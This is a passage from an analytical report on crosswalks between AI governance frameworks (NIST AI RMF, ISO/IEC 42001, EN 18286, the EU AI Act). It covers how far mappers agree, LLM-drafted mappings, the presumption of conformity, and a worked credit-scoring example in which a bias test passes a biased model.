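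Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that a White House order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence" and "SI", but leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) uses the new term in a framework that its examiners will apply to banks. Its chapters on testing, data governance, vendor risk and human oversight all have counterparts in NIST's framework, but its table of contents lists no crosswalk to NIST's. A bank that builds its own crosswalk by searching for shared terms may miss passages that differ only in what they call the technology.

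### Tables that record gaps

Other crosswalks on NIST's site leave some rows blank. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, which INCITS supplied, compares the framework with a standard on assessing the impact of AI systems. It covers NIST's 19 categories, each of which groups several subcategories, and has dashes for eight of them, including all four manage categories. This is plausible, because an impact assessment can identify a harm without anyone acting on it. A company can see from the dashes that it will need something else for that part of the work.

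The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 5339, a standard on AI applications, has gaps in both directions, and a one-way table would have shown only one set. In the copy that NIST hosts, two of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, "safe" and "privacy-enhanced", have no counterpart in the standard's discussion of trustworthiness. Three of the standard's characteristics, controllability, predictability and dependability, have no counterpart in NIST's list.

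The revised crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894 is the coarsest. It has four rows, one for each NIST function, and the row for the map function alone has more than a dozen ISO entries. Rows this broad are almost certain to contain at least one match. From ISO to NIST, a note that NIST publishes with the table identifies one ISO clause, on communication and consultation, that does not map to the framework. Another mapper might dispute this gap, because the framework has a category on engaging with the people who build, use or are affected by AI, and the table matches a different ISO clause, on establishing communication and consultation, to the govern function.

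The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, goes further and grades its matches. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes how the alliance compared its catalogue of 247 controls with five other documents, including AIC4 (a German government catalogue for AI cloud services) and AIUC-1 (a certification standard for AI agents).

| Compared with | Alliance's rating | Controls with no gap | Controls with a partial gap | Controls with a full gap |
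|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | Highest | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | High | 59% | 39% | 2% |
| AIUC-1 | High | 28% | 30% | 42% |
| EU AI Act | Moderate | 20% | 45% | 34% |
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Lower | 7% | 48% | 45% |

These figures are far more informative than a column of filled cells, but they only show how many of the alliance's own controls the other document covers. A company that has adopted all 247 controls can't learn from the table how much of the AI Act it has dealt with. Bregkou nevertheless cites the ISO figures as a reason to use the catalogue as an "implementation bridge" to ISO/IEC 42001. To support that, the alliance would have to go through the ISO clauses one at a time and look for a control that meets each.

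The ratings also depend on judgement. AIUC-1 has more full gaps than the AI Act but a higher rating, because 97 of its 104 full gaps are general security controls that AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to other standards. Excluding those 97 raises the share of controls with no gap from 28% to 47%. Bregkou gives a similar explanation for the AI Act's gaps, which is that the Act does not prescribe infrastructure security, but the Act's rating is not adjusted for this.

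ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, scores surprisingly well for a management standard compared with a catalogue that includes data-centre and encryption controls. Its companion standards may partly explain this score. Reavis (2025), in *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping*, says the previous version pointed to the information security standards ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 where these might close partial gaps. A company certified only to ISO/IEC 42001 would not necessarily have the controls in those two standards.

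The alliance's figures also show that matches can be unreliable when crosswalks are chained together. Microsoft found an ISO counterpart for every NIST outcome, and the alliance found at least a partial ISO counterpart for 98% of its controls. Someone who linked the two tables through ISO/IEC 42001 would expect the alliance's controls to match NIST's framework closely. But when the alliance compared them directly, it found no counterpart in NIST's texts for 45% of its controls.

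### Two mappers, one subject

None of the tables on NIST's site described above includes a measure of how closely independent mappers agree. The Cloud Security Alliance invited public comments on a draft of its ISO mapping (*AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping*, 2025). Comments can catch errors, but they don't measure independent agreement, because commenters start from the draft's matches instead of making their own.

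The Microsoft and INCITS tables are roughly comparable because both deal with impact assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 requires such assessments, and ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to do them. One can check whether each mapper connected each of NIST's 19 categories to impact assessment at all.

| | INCITS: connected | INCITS: not connected |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: connected | 9 categories | 3 categories |
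| Microsoft: not connected | 2 categories | 5 categories |

The two agree on 14 of 19 categories, or 74%. Some of that agreement would arise by luck, however. Microsoft connected 12 categories and INCITS 11, so two mappers who picked that many at random would agree on about 52% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.45

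A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement was middling, even though the question was about as easy as a mapping question can be. Only Microsoft found links with workforce diversity, the choice of metrics and prioritising risks, while only INCITS found links with accountability and categorising the system. The comparison is imperfect because the two ISO texts differ. For example, ISO/IEC 42005 has sections on describing a system and its data, which probably explains the match with categorisation.

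A crosswalk for transport systems shows how a more explicit method can help, and where it can still fail. Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *UGAF-ITS*, broke ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the NIST framework into 154 obligations and merged them into 12 controls. They applied three tests to each candidate pair:

1. **Intent:** do both obligations require the same action on the same thing, such as a dataset or a risk register?
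2. **Evidence:** would one document satisfy an assessor who asked about either?
3. **Strictness:** does every way of meeting one obligation also meet the other?

The tests force a mapper to be specific. Two obligations about datasets stay separate if one concerns data quality and the other concerns bias. When two obligations are merged and neither is stricter, the merged control has to include both. Butt and colleagues also set aside obligations that only an outside body can carry out, such as conformity assessment, and report them as gaps. Someone still has to decide whether two actions are the same, although they write that the three tests settle each classification "without further judgment". They have left a test of agreement between coders to later work.

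For now, their main check is a program that follows every link between an obligation and a control. It found no broken links. But their catalogue cites ISO controls numbered A.12 to A.18, while the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 are in groups A.2 to A.10. For instance, the control on human override points to A.15.3 and A.15.4, which do not exist. The program cannot detect these errors because it only checks the catalogue against itself. By their own account, the results concern the structure of the catalogue and do not show that a company is ready to comply.

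Their matches also differ from Microsoft's where the numbers are valid. For Measure 2.11, on bias, they cite the ISO control on data quality, while Microsoft cites two on impact assessment. For Measure 2.6, on safety, they cite controls on data and a group covering suppliers and customers, while Microsoft cites logs, monitoring, testing and risk assessment. The two tables share no ISO entry for either outcome. Data quality and impact assessment are both defensible starting points for work on bias, but companies that followed different tables could do quite different work.

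### How security vendors label the same threats

A larger measured case comes from cybersecurity. Endpoint detection products watch a company's computers and raise an alert when activity matches a rule. Vendors tag each rule with entries from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which at the time listed 191 techniques under 14 goals. The tags are in effect a crosswalk from a technical method to a framework, and vendors advertise the share of ATT&CK they cover.

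In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) examined 2,251 rules from three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. They searched the rules' descriptions for named threats, such as a particular piece of malware or a software flaw, and found 37 that appeared in at least two products' rules. They then compared the techniques the vendors had assigned to each threat.

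| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Threats with no technique in common between any two products | 19 of 37 (51%) |
| Threats with identical techniques | 1 of 37 (3%) |
| Labels on which products agreed, for all 37 threats | 37 of 296 (12.5%) |
| Labels on which all three agreed, for the 9 threats they shared | 4 of 141 (2.8%) |

Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because an attack has many stages and two vendors may have written rules for different ones. Virkud and colleagues therefore also looked at rules that detect the same behaviour. For example, Elastic and Splunk have nearly identical rules that fire when someone runs nslookup, a tool for looking up internet addresses, with certain options. Elastic tags its rule as a sign that an attacker is controlling the machine, while Splunk tags its rule as a sign of data theft. An analyst could reach a different conclusion about the same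 event depending on which product the company had bought.

Many ATT&CK techniques overlap, and in several cases both labels fitted MITRE's description, so the vendors were not being careless. For one flaw that lets an attacker gain extra privileges on a computer, Carbon Black chose "abuse elevation control mechanism", and the other two vendors chose "exploitation for privilege escalation". Carbon Black and Splunk also labelled similar rules within their own products differently.

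The overall coverage figures showed none of this. The three products covered 55%, 52% and 48% of the techniques, and they tended to concentrate on the same ones. Someone who compared only the totals would have concluded that the vendors broadly agreed. The totals also included many rules that the vendors rated minor. When Virkud and colleagues counted only the rules that Splunk and Elastic rated high risk, coverage fell by about half, to 25% and 26%.

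A member of MITRE's staff told the researchers that varied labels may not be a problem and could even be useful. That seems right if the labels are meant to help an experienced analyst understand an alert, but it is harder to accept once buyers use coverage as a score. Staff at a cyber risk assessment company said their customers relied on advertised coverage when choosing products and read 90% coverage as "90% secure".

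The result can't be used directly as an error rate for AI crosswalks, because the vendors worked without shared instructions and were labelling rules, not comparing clauses. But ATT&CK describes concrete actions on a computer, while clauses that ask for "responsible" development or "appropriate" oversight leave more room for interpretation. There is little reason to expect mappers to agree more often on such clauses without a stricter method.

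### Agreement under shared instructions

People can agree quite well when the question is narrow. *RegDivergence-101* (2026) compares passages from different jurisdictions' rules on medicines and related products. Two annotators labelled 101 pairs of passages according to whether the two agreed, the two diverged, or one was silent on the point. They gave the same label to 90% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.85, although their instructions were framed differently and neither had formal credentials in regulatory affairs. Their agreement was almost perfect on silence (0.98) and lower on whether two passages agreed or diverged (about 0.8).

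This is encouraging for crosswalks that record gaps, because mappers may find it easier to agree that a text lacks something than to agree on how well it matches. But the annotators received preselected pairs. Someone who maps a whole standard also has to find the relevant passages among dozens of clauses, and the Microsoft table suggests that mappers can make mistakes at that step too.

Reported agreement can also vary with the statistic used. In *PrivDev* (2026), a language model matched types of personal data found in software code to a standard privacy vocabulary, and people then judged the matches. Raw agreement was 72%. The same judgements scored 0.251 on alpha, which corrects for chance, and 0.877 on Gwet's AC2.

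Such a spread can occur when reviewers accept nearly everything. Two people who each approved 90% of rows at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), so a correction for chance gives little credit for high agreement. The correction can be too harsh if most rows are right. *PrivDev* set its pass mark in advance, at 0.70 for raw agreement and AC2, and the mapping passed. A reader who saw only alpha would have rated the mapping much lower, which is a good reason to publish the individual judgements along with the summary.

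Some disagreements arose from the mapping task itself. European data protection law gives special protection to information such as political opinions, and a company can create such information by profiling people from ordinary data. The category of the original data doesn't show whether this happens, because that depends on how the company uses the data. *PrivDev* therefore treats agreement as a sign that a match is plausible, not as proof of compliance.

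Legal experts also differ in how strict they are. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), they read excerpts about AI systems and rated from one to five how probable it was that each complied with a given article of the AI Act. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.651. One harsh annotator and one generous one accounted for much of the disagreement, and without them alpha rose to 0.786. Judging compliance is harder than matching texts, but a crosswalk by a single author carries the same risk, because a reader can't tell whether the mapper was harsh or generous.

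### Mappings drafted by language models

Language models now write the first drafts of many mappings, including the vendor's mappings between ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act discussed earlier. Early work focused on retrieval. *Cyber Knowledge Completion Using Large Language Models* (2024) compared two ways of linking ATT&CK with CAPEC, another catalogue of attack patterns. The simpler method paired each entry with the entries most similar in wording. The other retrieved candidates and had a language model choose among them, which produced fewer incorrect matches.

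More recent studies test models on judgements related to mapping. In *Towards the Development of an LLM-Based Methodology for Automated Security Profiling* (2026), models drafted sets of security controls under Ukrainian rules. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched the expert's judgement on 75% of decisions, and 15% of its controls needed only minor edits. ChatGPT more often asked the user for clarification, which may be better in compliance work because a confident wrong answer fills a row in the mapping that a question would leave open.

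*ReCon* (2026) tested eight much smaller models, which a company can run on modest hardware, on whether policy evidence conformed to each of the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 75%, where guessing would score 50%, and four scored below 60%. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these scores are a poor guide to what the technology can do. The scores do matter to a company whose compliance tool runs on a small model to save money or keep its documents in-house.

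A safer design lets the model propose and a fixed set of rules decide. In *AspisAI* (2026), a language model suggests relationships between requirements in different standards, and the program accepts a suggestion only if:

- both requirement numbers exist in its database;
- the type of relationship is one that it allows;
- the relationship is consistent with the mappings that NIST has published.

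Otherwise it flags the suggestion as a probable hallucination. With an accurate list of ISO controls, the first rule would have caught the reference to A.15.3 in the transport crosswalk. The third rule treats existing mappings as correct, so the program would repeat any mistakes in them and could reject a correct match that nobody had published yet.

Testing a model against a published table has the same weakness. The model may have been trained on Microsoft's crosswalk and learned to reproduce it, including the pairing of bias evaluation with impact assessment. A high score would then show only that the model had copied one mapper's choices. To find out whether the model's matches are right, the tester would need to have several people map the same clauses independently, with the option of leaving a row blank, and then compare the model's matches with theirs.

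## When does following a standard count as obeying the law?

The crosswalks that vendors, industry groups and standards committees publish have no legal force. A company can show one to a regulator, but the regulator can reject every match in it. By contrast, Article 40 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to presume that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference the European Commission has published in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law.

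This presumption of conformity applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". A company that follows a standard on human oversight, for example, is not thereby presumed to meet the requirements for training data.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the effect as a shift in the burden of proof, because public authorities then have to disprove conformity. Suppose a lender's credit-scoring system followed a cited standard on data governance, and a regulator suspected the training data were biased. The regulator would have to show that the lender hadn't followed the standard, or that the system broke the law anyway. Without a cited standard, the lender would have to show how its own methods meet the Act.

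According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, the presumption applies to AI systems that providers develop in accordance with the standards. It does not depend on a certificate. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post on the first of these standards, that providers of most high-risk systems may assess their own conformity, while certain biometric systems need an outside assessor. A lender could therefore claim the presumption before anyone outside the company had looked at its system. The claim would fail if the system did not conform, but a regulator might find that out only after the lender had turned away creditworthy people.

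The Commission is supposed to check coverage before it publishes a reference to a standard. Its internal checklist, *OJEU CITATION EC CHECKLIST*, limits publication to standards that satisfy the relevant legal requirements, and limits the presumption to the requirements they actually cover. NIST's review of the crosswalks on its site is much lighter, and no legal duty depends on it.

Most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but the standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites this delay as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that score credit applicants or select job candidates, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

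### EN 18286 and its three crosswalks

The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, an announcement by CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that wrote the standard, links it mainly to Article 17, which requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission had first asked for standards more than three years earlier, in May 2023.

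According to Smith, Article 17 requires a provider to have a strategy for complying with the Act, controls on design and testing, procedures for handling data, a risk management system, monitoring after sale, reporting of serious incidents, and a way of communicating with authorities. The provider must also keep records, secure its resources and define who is responsible for what.

The October 2025 draft, part of which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines quality as the fulfilment of regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The definition leaves out customer satisfaction, which is central to quality in the general standard ISO 9001. The draft defines effectiveness as ISO/IEC 42001 does, but gives a company less freedom to choose its planned results, because a quality objective must be a measurable goal that ensures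 the system consistently meets the law. A lender could still choose a weak measure of fairness, but a goal unrelated to its legal duties would not meet this definition.

The draft has three crosswalks at the back. Annex C maps the standard to ISO 9001, Annex D maps it to ISO/IEC 42001, and Annex ZA maps it to the requirements of the AI Act that it aims to cover. All three are labelled "informative", which means that they add no requirements of their own, but Annex ZA has a legal role that the other two lack. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference, the presumption of conformity under Article 40 depends on which legal requirements the standard covers, and the drafters record that coverage in Annex ZA.

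The rows in the three tables mean different things. A row in Annex ZA implies that a provider who meets the listed clauses of the standard also meets the legal requirement beside them. In set theory mapping, this means the clauses must contain or equal the requirement. A row in Annex D shows which existing procedures a company with ISO/IEC 42001 certification might reuse. It doesn't establish that either clause satisfies the other, so a company can't use Annex D to show that its ISO certificate satisfies EN 18286, and then use Annex ZA to show that it meets the legal requirements.

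### What EN 18286 leaves to other standards

A quality management system organises the work of complying with the Act, but much of the technical content is in other standards. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a webinar by the British certification body BSI, places EN 18286 at the centre of a set of standards. In July 2026 the others still had the prefix "prEN", which marks a draft.

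| Subject | Part of the AI Act | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Article 17 | EN 18286 |
| Risk management | Article 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Data governance | Article 10 | prEN 18284 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Articles 12 to 14 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Article 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | Article 15 | prEN 18282 |

Naderi and colleagues state that EN 18286 is not a risk management system, although Article 17 requires a provider to include one in its quality management. Someone making a crosswalk could easily miss this distinction and put EN 18286 in the row for Article 9 because it has a clause called "Actions to address risks". A reader could then conclude that a company following EN 18286 also has the presumption of conformity for risk management.

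For each technical requirement, the draft lets a provider choose from cited harmonised standards, common specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards, and other technical solutions. In one of the draft's examples, a maker of fall detectors uses a method it developed itself, based on a detailed risk assessment. Such a company could conform fully to EN 18286, but its own method would not carry a presumption of conformity with the law. A hospital buying the detectors would need to ask which requirements the maker had met through a cited standard and which through its own method.

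It is also unclear whether the presumption covers Article 17. Article 40(1) applies it to the requirements for high-risk systems in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, such as those on risk management, data and documentation, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The European Commission's standardisation request likewise describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. Smith, writing before the standard was final, said only that it would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17.

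The Digital Omnibus supports the wider reading. It adds a paragraph to Article 40 requiring the Commission to request standards that help companies obtain a "presumption of conformity with the requirements or obligations" in both Section 2 and Section 3. Lawmakers evidently assume that a standard can give a presumption for Article 17, and the Commission published the reference to EN 18286. A provider who relies on EN 18286 has good arguments, but the sentence that creates the presumption still mentions only Section 2. A court may have to settle the point if a regulator contests it.

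For some products with high-risk AI, a manufacturer needs 100% obligation coverage to avoid an outside assessment. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer skip that assessment if it has applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Under the Digital Omnibus, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering every requirement in Section 2. A company that had followed cited standards for everything except cybersecurity would lose the option, even if a vendor's page showed a high coverage percentage.

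The people who fill in Annex ZA therefore have some power. Experts join the drafting committee through their national standards bodies, and the Commission sends observers but does not write the standards. If the drafters claimed too much coverage and the Commission missed it, regulators would have to disprove conformity that the standard had never secured. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness in how these bodies develop the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

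A company can also get credit for applying EN 18286 where it has little legal meaning, such as to a customer service chatbot that is not high-risk. Naderi and colleagues estimate that about 47% of the standard's clauses could be assessed as written for such a system, 37% would need reinterpretation, and 16% depend on legal duties that the provider doesn't have. They conclude that these companies can use the standard as a management tool but not to show legal conformity. Since quality here means fulfilling the Act's requirements, and few of them apply to the chatbot, a customer would learn very little from a certificate of quality.

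### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give the presumption

Following ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, does not formally count as obeying the Act because the Commission has not published a reference to it under the Act. European standards bodies can adopt international standards in full, but the Commission considers that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not align with the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard instead.

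Smith adds that a harmonised standard must not leave a provider to make arbitrary choices, such as which controls to select from the list in ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate for a standard that leaves the choice of controls open can't establish that its holder has met a particular legal requirement.

Naderi and colleagues compared six elements of Article 17 with what two ISO standards provide. Their blanks are more informative than most filled rows.

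| Article 17 element | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance strategy, including conformity assessment | Blank | Blank |
| Design, verification and validation of each system | General rules on making products | Requirements for processes, with optional controls |
| Data management | Blank | Optional controls |
| Monitoring after sale | Blank | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
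| Reporting serious incidents | Blank | Blank |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Blank | Blank |

A notified body is an outside assessor that a government has designated under EU product law. Three of the six cells for ISO/IEC 42001 are blank, and the other three fall short of what Article 17 requires. On monitoring, for instance, a company could evaluate how well its management system is running without collecting any data on how a product behaves after sale.

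Another mapper could easily have filled two of the blanks with optional ISO/IEC 42001 controls on the right topic, one on planning how to tell users about incidents and the other on a company's obligations to report information to interested parties. But a lender could have a plan for telling its branches about a faulty model and still fail to report a serious incident to the authorities, which Article 73 of the Act requires. BSI's blanks are better for readers who want to know whether a company has met its legal duty, though the two controls would have helped readers looking for procedures to build on.

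BSI sells certification and training for both standards, so it has a commercial reason to tell holders of one certificate that they need more. One of its slides also wrongly claims that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will have to undergo a third-party assessment, when many providers may assess themselves. Still, the comparison's main finding agrees with the view of the Commission, which does not sell certificates.

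A certified company can use its ISO work as evidence under the Act, but it has to make the argument itself. Smith's *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* explains that a provider using a standard without the presumption must show in its quality management documentation how the standard's requirements connect to those of the law. This means writing a crosswalk and being ready to defend each row. Smith considers this a heavier burden of proof but a considerably flexible option, and he expects it to be common until the Commission has cited more standards.

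### Do Dhiman's three differences hold up?

Dhiman argues against treating the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as interchangeable because they differ in legal status, in what they govern and in how they define risk. He calls it a category error "with liability consequences" to offer a voluntary certificate as evidence of compliance with a statute. Risk ratings under the three texts can also conflict. A credit-scoring system is high-risk under the Act even if a company measures the remaining risk and finds it modest. Dhiman advises companies to record each rating separately and not let a favourable measurement override the legal classification.

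Naderi and colleagues seem at first to have evidence against his view. They rate the overlap between ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 as "high" in all six management areas they compare, including leadership, planning, support and documented information. A company that has already done most of this work for one standard could fairly ask why it should get no legal credit for it.

Dhiman is right about legal status, but the extra work in practice may be small. Article 40 allows a company to rely on parts of a harmonised standard, so it could in principle seek credit for individual clauses of EN 18286. It can't do this by meeting a similar clause in a different document. But if its training records or management reviews already satisfy the wording of EN 18286, it can submit the same records as proof. Where the texts really overlap, the company has to check its evidence again but may not have to produce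 more.

The texts also differ in what they govern, though standard-writers can bridge that difference. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, while EN 18286 defines its scope as a specific set of AI systems. Naderi and colleagues describe EN 18286 as having an organisation layer and a product layer. The product layer sets rules for each system's design, testing, data, documentation and monitoring. They find the overlap between the two standards weakest in this layer, as we would expect from Dhiman's argument. The drafters closed the gap by writing new requirements, but someone compiling a crosswalk cannot close it by adding rows to a table.

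Naderi and colleagues' high rating for planning is the hardest to accept. Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers assessing and treating AI risks. Clause 6.1 of the CEN draft covers only risks to the functioning of the quality management system, while Clause 8.1 covers risks from the AI system itself. Compliance software that paired clauses by number would send a user looking for the risk of unfair loan refusals to a clause about failures of the management system. Naderi and colleagues call the ratings their own assessment and give no criteria for "high", so another mapper can't test them.

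The two standards also define risk differently. The CEN draft defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, where harm includes interference with people's fundamental rights. Under the definition in ISO/IEC 42001, a lender could list as risks the chance that a competitor builds a better model, or even the chance of unexpectedly high profits. A risk register that is complete under one standard could therefore have few entries in common with a register that is complete under the other.

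But Dhiman probably overstates how far the Act relies on lists. Under the Digital Omnibus, an AI component counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, which depends on what failure would do in a particular product. Some systems on the Act's list are also not classed as high-risk if they pose no significant risk of harm, and the provider has to document that assessment before putting the system on the market. Once a system is classed as high-risk, the provider has to assess its risks in context, much as a user of the NIST framework would. Measurement therefore has some influence on the legal verdict, though the two can still differ.

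### When one law accepts work done under another

Some provisions of the AI Act also give a company legal credit for meeting another law, and each sets a condition.

Cybersecurity is the clearest case. If a high-risk system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and meets that law's essential requirements, the Digital Omnibus treats it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers those requirements. The system must still meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements separately. A crosswalk that only paired the Cyber Resilience Act with Article 15 would hide these limits.

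Certain organisations that deploy high-risk systems must carry out an impact assessment on fundamental rights, and many will already have done one on data protection. If the earlier assessment already meets one of the obligations for the new one, they may refer to it instead of writing the same text again, but the reference doesn't create compliance. For example, if a public agency had examined only how it stored applicants' data, a reference to that assessment would not show whether its system discriminated against some of them.

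Lawmakers have also given the Commission power to decide that an existing product law protects people to the same degree as a particular requirement of the AI Act. The Commission can then limit how that requirement applies, but it must specify the products, requirements and conditions. A company can't claim this relief based on its own judgment that two laws are equivalent.

Because the conditions differ so much, a map of legal links needs to record the type of each link. In *Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method*, Fabiano (2026) built such a map for fourteen instruments, made up of the AI Act and the laws around it. He separates what he calls a "bounded presumption of conformity" from looser links, such as two laws that affect the same activity without mentioning each other. To check a link from law A to law B, he reconstructs it starting from B and compares the result with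 both texts. He found six wrong article numbers, three wrong descriptions of a link's legal character, and one case in which two published descriptions of the same link disagreed.

Misdescribing how a standard relates to a law is probably more dangerous than citing the wrong article number, because a reader who looks up the wrong article will usually notice that it is about something else. If the reader mistakes a loose link between the standard and the law for a presumption of conformity, they may find nothing odd in either text and could stop collecting evidence that the law still requires.

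### A framework as a defence

Colorado's original AI Act included an affirmative defence for companies that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. A company that raises an affirmative defence normally has to prove the facts it relies on, whereas under Article 40 the law presumes conformity and an EU regulator has to disprove it.

Those facts would be hard to establish for the NIST framework, because nobody issues certificates for it and its outcomes are optional. A lender might show that it had evaluated its model for bias and documented the results, as Measure 2.11 provides, even if the results showed that the model discriminated. It could also cite outcomes on responding to risks, but a court would have to decide how many of the 72 outcomes a company must achieve to have followed the framework. ISO/IEC 42001 does have auditors and certificates, but a company's certificate might cover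 a different product line from the one that led to the lawsuit.

Article 40 avoids part of this problem by giving legal credit only for the requirements that a standard covers. If EN 18286 does not cover the rule a company has broken, the company gets no presumption of conformity with that rule, however closely it followed the standard. A defence that names a whole framework needs a similar limit, or a company could answer a discrimination claim with proof of good record-keeping. Colorado's defence disappeared with the original act, but legislators elsewhere who want to reward companies for following a framework will have to decide whether the part a company followed must relate to the harm.

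## What is lost between a clause and a technical method?

Suppose a lender builds an AI system to score credit applicants. Article 10(2)(f) of the AI Act requires it to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 10(2)(g) requires it to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases it identifies. The European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text with the 2026 amendments, specifies no metric or passing threshold. The lender also wants to meet NIST's Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, and the impact assessment requirement in ISO/IEC 42001, but someone there still has to choose a method.

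Suppose the lender's data scientists compare the model's approval rates for two groups of applicants, and pass the model if the lower rate divided by the higher one is above 0.8. A compliance officer then enters this test in a crosswalk beside all three clauses.

### A biased model that passes its test

The table shows invented results for 10,000 applicants. "Creditworthy" means that the applicant would repay the loan.

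| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Creditworthy applicants | 4,800 | 1,200 |
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 3,840 | 660 |
| Other applicants approved | 160 | 240 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 45% |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | 960 (20%) | 540 (45%) |
| Correct decisions | 86% | 61% |

The ratio of the approval rates is 45 / 50 = 0.90, so the model passes. Yet it rejects 45% of the creditworthy applicants in group B and only 20% of those in group A. Group B is no riskier, since 60% of the applicants in each group are creditworthy, but the model predicts repayment much less accurately for group B.

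The test doesn't detect this because it counts all approvals, whether or not the applicant will repay. The model approves 30% of the group B applicants who won't repay, compared with 5% in group A, and these bad loans bring group B's approval rate close to group A's. The lender could raise the ratio to 1.00 just by approving another 100 people in group B who won't repay. If the data scientists had compared approval rates among creditworthy applicants only, the ratio would have been 55 / 80 = 0.69, and the model would have failed.

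The test can also fail a model that makes no mistakes. If only 40% of group B were creditworthy and the model approved exactly the creditworthy applicants, the approval rates would be 60% and 40%, a ratio of 0.67.

The data scientists had a practical reason for their choice. They can calculate approval rates from the model's decisions alone, but to count wrongful refusals they need to know which refused applicants would have repaid. A lender doesn't normally find this out, because it never lends to them. It could spend time and money estimating the number, either from how those people handled loans from other lenders or by approving a small random sample of applicants the model would refuse.

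Either comparison also requires the lender to know each applicant's group, which may be sensitive personal data. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus extended the legal basis for processing such data to detect certain biases, so lenders now have less reason to avoid the comparison.

The chosen method also examines the wrong thing, because Article 10(2)(f) is about data sets and the data scientists looked only at the model's decisions. The article applies especially when a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as they would if this lender retrained the model on its own loan records. Of the 4,000 loans to group A, 160 (4%) would go bad, compared with 240 of the 900 loans to group B (27%). The new model would learn that borrowers in group B are nearly seven times as risky, although the two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy.

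A weak examination under Article 10(2)(f) also leaves the lender with less to do under Article 10(2)(g), which covers the biases the examination identified. Since the model passed, the lender has no bias on record to mitigate. It can file the result under Measure 2.11 as a documented evaluation and cite it in its ISO impact assessment as a reason to expect little harm to group B. All three rows are then filled, even though the lender has turned away 540 creditworthy people.

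### Five ways for a method to fall short

The lender's test failed mainly because it measured a different property from the one that matters under the clause. This also happens with language models. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that the French bank BNP Paribas uses to review language models before deployment. All four models tested received a privacy score of exactly 0.728, because the test scans 230 synthetic bank documents for planted names and contact details and never involves the model. Quériaux and colleagues explain this openly, but someone who saw only the label "privacy" and the number would probably think the score reflected the model's behavior.

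A method can also measure the right property under conditions that differ from those of actual use. The lender might test its model on people who applied at a branch and then launch it in a phone app with younger customers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some mathematics benchmarks reuse questions from an exam in which the examiners kept the arithmetic easy because students couldn't use a calculator. A good score on those questions doesn't predict how well a model will handle large numbers.

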